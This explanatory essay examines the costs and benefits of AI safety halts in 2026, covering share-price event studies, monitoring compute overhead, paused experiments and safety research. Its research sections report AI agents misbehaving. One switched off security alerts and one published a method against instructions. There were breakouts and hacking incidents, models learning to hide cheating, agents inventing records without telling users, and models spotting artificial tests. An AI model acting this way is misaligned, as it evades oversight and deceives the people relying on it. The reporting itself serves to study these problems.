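Economists use event studies to estimate how a piece of news affected a share price. They work out how the share normally moves with the market, usually from 100 or more trading days. The normal return is α + β*R*, where *R* is the market's return that day, β is how strongly the share follows the market and α is its average drift. The abnormal return is the share's actual return on the day of the news minus its normal return. Suppose a share with a β of 1.5 and no drift falls 4 per cent on a day when the market falls 1 per cent. Its normal return is −1.5 per cent, so its abnormal return is −2.5 per cent. If its unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 2 per cent, a fall of that size is not unusual. Researchers average over many similar events so that chance movements and unrelated news tend to cancel out.

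Researchers have measured how markets reacted to some AI news. Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang found that in the weeks after ChatGPT's launch, shares in companies more exposed to generative AI outperformed those in less exposed companies by about 0.4 per cent a day. They had a large number of listed companies to compare.

There is much less share-price data for safety halts. OpenAI has no listed shares, and Anthropic's began trading only on 19 November 2026. Of the halts in the table, only those Anthropic announced on 30 November could have moved the developer's own share price on the day. For the rest, researchers would have to use the share prices of suppliers and investors, which move for many other reasons.

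### Chip shares on 14 September

Amodei called for slower AI development on Saturday 12 September, and Altman and Musk agreed with him. On Monday, the main US chip index was down 6 per cent in early trading, according to the Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*. In *Musk And Altman Back Amodei's AI Slowdown Call*, Scott (2026) reported a fall of 5.9 per cent for the session.

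The size of the fall in share prices depended on the time of day. At their lowest, Nvidia was down 4.3 per cent and Intel 8 per cent, according to Mint's *US market crash*. The Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) put Nvidia's fall at 3 per cent and Intel's at 6 per cent. Meta was down more than 1.4 per cent in early trading, but Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026) reported that it rose that day, as did Microsoft and Alphabet.

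The abnormal return also depends on the benchmark. At the day's lows, the S&P 500 was down 0.6 per cent and the Nasdaq Composite 1.7 per cent. If Nvidia normally moved in step with the market, its abnormal return would be −3.7 per cent against the S&P 500 and −2.6 per cent against the Nasdaq. The Nasdaq includes many AI companies, so adjusting for it removes part of the effect being measured.

Investors had several other worries that day. Markets expected the US Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week for the first time in more than three years. Chip shares had already fallen 14 per cent since June, according to *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact* (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama, 2026).

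Altman had also said over the weekend that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. That probably explains much of the 11 per cent fall in SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI. SoftBank had also fallen on similar news in June, when investors learned both that GPT-5.6 would have a limited release and that OpenAI might delay its share sale, according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026).

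Still, the differences in how companies' shares moved suggest that the calls for a slowdown had some effect. Chipmakers fell furthest, while finanzen.at's *OpenAI, Anthropic Call for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that cybersecurity shares jumped. A rise in interest rates alone would not obviously explain this difference. Roytburg thought investors were beginning to distinguish companies that need endless spending on AI from those that could profit by cutting it.

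### Anthropic's shares on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose $14.57 on the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay in an essay, closing 15.9 per cent higher at $106.45. They had been up only about 7 per cent in the morning. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. Tech Trenches said it therefore could not tell how much of the rise was due to the essay. But index purchases don't guarantee a rise. SpaceX fell nearly 7 per cent on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

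An event study of that day would have almost no normal period to compare it with, because the shares had traded on only six earlier days and their price had swung widely. Anthropic sold the shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 and ended the first day at about $97, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026). They then fell below $83 before recovering.

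Investors had also had five weeks to take much of the news into account, because the prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month on 26 October. The 14-day wait and the January date were new, but so was Amodei's detailed plan for legislation. Investors could have bought the shares because they expected new rules to burden Anthropic's smaller rivals. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson had told the Los Angeles Times in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were now large enough to shape regulation and so prevent competition.

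The direct cost of the delay would be hard to see in the share price. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic takes in about $8 billion in six weeks. Losing all of that, which is unlikely because existing models stay on sale, would cost it about half a per cent of its pre-announcement market value of roughly $1.7 trillion. The shares moved by far more than that on the first day. A lasting loss of customers to OpenAI could cost much more, but investors would need months to see it.

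### Whether investors punish caution

Anthropic's case is evidence against one argument executives can make for releasing quickly, that investors will punish a cautious company heavily and immediately. Its shares rose on 30 November, though index buying could have hidden a smaller negative reaction. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay in its prospectus and still sold its shares for more than the $70 to $78 it first proposed, though nobody knows what they would have sold for without the delay.

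September's falls are poor evidence for the claim, because the chipmakers that lost value had not paused anything. Investors feared that the chipmakers' customers would buy fewer chips. Some thought a slower pace would help the AI industry as a whole. Billy Leung of the fund manager Global X told Burgess and colleagues that companies would have longer to earn money from what they had already built. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis expected no material slowdown.

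There is stronger evidence that an industry-wide slowdown threatens suppliers than that a short pause threatens the developer that makes it. Anthropic may provide a cleaner test in January if it extends its delay on a day with little other news. Investors would then be reacting to information that was not in the prospectus, and their reaction could be compared with more weeks of ordinary trading.

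## What halts cost developers' research

Investors can't see most of the losses from a halt, because much of the loss falls on researchers whose experiments stop or move to older models. Nearly all the evidence comes from developers, who can benefit from making the losses look large or small. OpenAI's reference to "great cost" in August 2026 made it look serious about safety after the Hugging Face attack. The same month, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report to argue that it didn't need to pause while its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic announced its own pretraining delay three months later.

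### Computing power

OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent applies only to inference, or running a model to produce output. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every word or part of a word and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI said the increase varies a lot from one training or testing job to another.

On a fixed number of chips, a 20 per cent monitoring overhead cuts the output of a job that consists entirely of monitored inference by a sixth (1/1.2 is about 83 per cent). Over 12 weeks, the job loses as much as it would in a two-week stop, and the loss continues for as long as the monitoring does. The loss across OpenAI is smaller, but The Next Web noted that the company did not disclose how much of its computing it monitors. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers, so it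 comes out of the research budget.

Monitoring seems to interrupt little work. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic screens every action its AI agents take on its main internal platform, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions.

Investigating an incident is cheap by comparison. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the July attack. Anthropic spent more than $50 million a day on short-term computing alone in the third quarter.

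A halt can also free computing power for safety research. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research computing power. The estimate covers the week of 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That week may not be typical. Moving another five percentage points to safety would give that work 83 per cent more computing power and leave all other research with about 5 per cent less. Safety teams would still need enough people and worthwhile experiments to use it.

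### Experiments that had to wait

Many of OpenAI's Astra jobs were still on hold a month after the July attack, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A queue for more secure systems can delay even a short experiment by weeks.

Customers noticed little of the pause because OpenAI kept working on its products and smaller training runs. Sam Altman said new models would still arrive soon and the pause would affect later ones. Mia Glaese, a research leader at OpenAI, told reporters the company would meet higher safety standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development" (Outlook Business, *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*). Both were trying to restore confidence in the company, and neither gave a figure for the delay.

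The halt of OpenAI's model for long tasks shows more clearly what researchers can lose. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a decades-old problem in geometry. It had also found a faster way to train a small language model and, against its instructions, published the method on a public website. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by thezvi, reports that the next six record-setting entries in a public contest used that method. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called it a good sign that the company had sacrificed "internal acceleration" by withdrawing a "well loved system". He was praising his employer, but he also confirmed that staff had wanted to keep using the model and that its absence slowed them down.

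### Staff who lose access or leave

Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation said the US order of June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped even Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research and development. He called the order "not well thought-out" in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*. The article described him as one of several experts who favour export controls on advanced models, so he had less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate the harm.

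If any of Anthropic's safeguards engineers were foreign, the order also kept them from testing a fix on the affected model. A permanent order would have forced the company to divide its research teams by nationality.

Researchers may also leave if their employer won't release their work, as the creators of LaMDA did at Google. The best-known departures of 2026, however, were over too little caution. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn and said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" (quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). People who resign in protest want the public to know why, whereas an engineer bored by a halt can quietly join a rival, so public resignations probably understate how many people leave because of delays.

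### Faults that appear only in real use

Developers can't observe how a model behaves in ordinary work until people use it. OpenAI once found that an agent had switched off security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as covering automatic warnings too. A tester would have had to anticipate that misunderstanding to write a test for it.

The model for long tasks had also passed its tests before staff found its faults. The Indian Express's *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model* reported that OpenAI had concluded that tests before deployment will never fully match real use. If that is right, delaying all use of a model also delays the discovery of its faults.

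This argument suits a company that wants to release models early. But OpenAI's best examples come from its own staff using models under close monitoring, so they support limited internal deployment much more than a quick public launch.

In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that its researchers use models differently from other people. Safeguards that block an action also prevent researchers from seeing what the model would have done next, so they may learn less from a safer deployment.

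Critics doubt that developers learn the right lesson from the faults they find. thezvi argued that repeated use works if it leads a developer to the underlying problem, but that one who only patches each new symptom is "sitting on a time bomb". In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano described evidence that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If so, reported incidents could fall either because the model behaves better or because it hides its misbehaviour better.

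Developers have partial substitutes for real use. OpenAI can replay past conversations, with personal details removed, and see how a new model would continue them. It also has AI agents search for situations in which the model misbehaves, and these agents have caught models inventing replacement records without telling the user. Both methods can continue while a public release is on hold. But a model may detect that a replayed task is artificial, and neither method works if the developer has stopped running the model altogether.

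### Safety research on a halted model

Safety researchers want to study the newest model because it may have faults that older ones lack. It may also easily detect that a test is artificial when an older model did not. How much a halt hinders this research depends on what the developer stops.

| What stops | What safety researchers lose | What they can still study |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model | Earlier access to that model | Every existing model |
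| Reinforcement learning on a model | Later versions of it | The last version saved before the halt |
| All internal use of the newest model | Experiments on it and its help with their work | Older models |
| Public release | Reports from outside users | The finished model, inside the company |

Stopping internal use does the most damage because researchers also use models as assistants. In an April 2026 demonstration at Anthropic, nine Claude agents worked in parallel on a safety problem, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results. They closed 97 per cent of the task's performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, about 89 each, and their computing cost roughly $18,000.

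Anthropic had an interest in showing what Claude could do, and one task with a clear score is a poor guide to research in general. But if the result holds even partly for other safety problems, switching off the best model would slow the people trying to make it safe. Going back to the previous model would recover some of the lost speed, depending on how much better the new one was.

### Exemptions for safety work

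A developer can reduce this conflict by letting safety researchers continue while others wait. OpenAI moved safety researchers' jobs to secure systems first, and Anthropic exempts safety research from its 14-day wait. OpenAI's method takes longer, but it does not assume that safety work is harmless. The July attack began during an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, which most people would call safety work, so an exemption would have let the same kind of test continue.

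It is also hard to decide which research qualifies. OpenAI retrained its long-task model to remember users' instructions better, which made it less likely to exceed its permissions but also more useful. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, as a way to make AI follow human wishes. The method later helped make ChatGPT possible.

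Anthropic had to separate safety work from capability work to produce its 6 per cent figure. Soni reported that the company counted computing as capability work when it served both purposes equally, so the figure may understate how much research improves safety. During a halt, Anthropic would have a reason to classify borderline projects as safety research, because they could then continue.

Anthropic has discussed reserving a share of computing power for safety research and limiting the share available to AI research agents, according to EconoTimes. An outsider with access to usage records could check the limit on agents without judging the purpose of each experiment. Checking the reserved share would require a definition of safety research, and neither rule would stop researchers from later using a safety result to build a stronger model.

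### How a halt can help research

Dario Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he recalled that nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time, because models could not yet act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying their risks to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models can do both, so he thinks another year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. The Indian Express listed his priorities for that time as better day-to-day operations, alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing.

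His comparison also suggests an objection. If researchers learned too little from 2023's models about those of 2026, they may not learn enough from today's models about those of 2029. Amodei can reply that today's models already cheat and work together against instructions, so researchers can study the behaviour they fear while it is still fairly easy to contain. It is unclear how much their findings will apply to stronger models, and a pause would give them time to test this on the models they have.

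The plan also suits Anthropic. Amodei wants rivals to slow down together, so that developers can do this work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* asked whether the leading companies wanted safety or a strategic retreat, and doubted that commercial rivals would restrain themselves as scientists sometimes have. It cited the 1975 Asilomar conference on DNA research, where biologists who had voluntarily stopped some experiments agreed that most could resume with precautions matched to the risk.

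Some people with less to gain commercially want to go further. Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee but was speaking for himself, argued that developers should probably slow down now to build the security and risk management they will need to stop safely later. He also leads a centre that works on a fallback approach to alignment, so a slowdown would give his own research more time.

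Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that alignment researchers need many years, even with AI's help. He also argued that developers should pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate with China. Lifland works for the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts have long emphasised the danger of AI. If he is right, a six-week delay does almost nothing for alignment unless it leads to a much longer one.

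A short halt can also save research time by preventing an accident that would cause a longer halt. Suppose an accident would stop all of a developer's research for 26 weeks. A two-week halt saves time on average if it lowers the chance of that accident by more than 7.7 percentage points (2 divided by 26). If the halt stops only a third of the developer's research, the threshold falls to about 2.6 points.

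In aviation, US regulators grounded Boeing's 737 Max for 20 months after its second fatal crash. Homeland Security News Wire blamed Boeing's decision to hide the aircraft's limitations on pressure to catch up with Airbus. AI developers have not faced a comparable forced halt, though an injunction in California's suit against OpenAI could impose one.

### What OpenAI gained from its pauses

OpenAI has described more results from its 2026 pauses than Anthropic has from its pretraining delay, which is still under way. Most of OpenAI's results concern containment and monitoring. For example, according to Business Standard, OpenAI found weaknesses in its remaining connections to outside services and reported them to the vendors, so other customers could benefit too. OpenAI said the search used a vast amount of computing power but did not say how much it cost.

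On 29 September, during its second pause, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. They advise developers to avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, to keep records that agents cannot alter, and to stop a run automatically after a serious alert. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quoted the company calling safety cases, its structured arguments that a run is safe, an "aspirational north star". OpenAI was therefore about to restart training before it could make the kind of safety case it wanted.

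OpenAI learned less about why models misbehave. On 6 September, after the first pause, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common, according to The Indian Express' *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay*. His admission about alignment and monitoring did not help OpenAI sell Astra, which it had announced days earlier, so it is more believable than the company's praise for its own safeguards.

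Engineers could have built some of the new monitoring while training continued, but OpenAI would then have been running risky jobs with defences it knew were weak. The second breakout exposed a gap that had gone unnoticed during the first pause. It is little evidence either way about Amodei's hopes for alignment research, because two weeks is far shorter than the year or two he thinks that work might take.

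The amount of research lost to a halt is just as hard to check, because it depends on how much the developer would have done in that time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Even with access to that evidence, METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret it.
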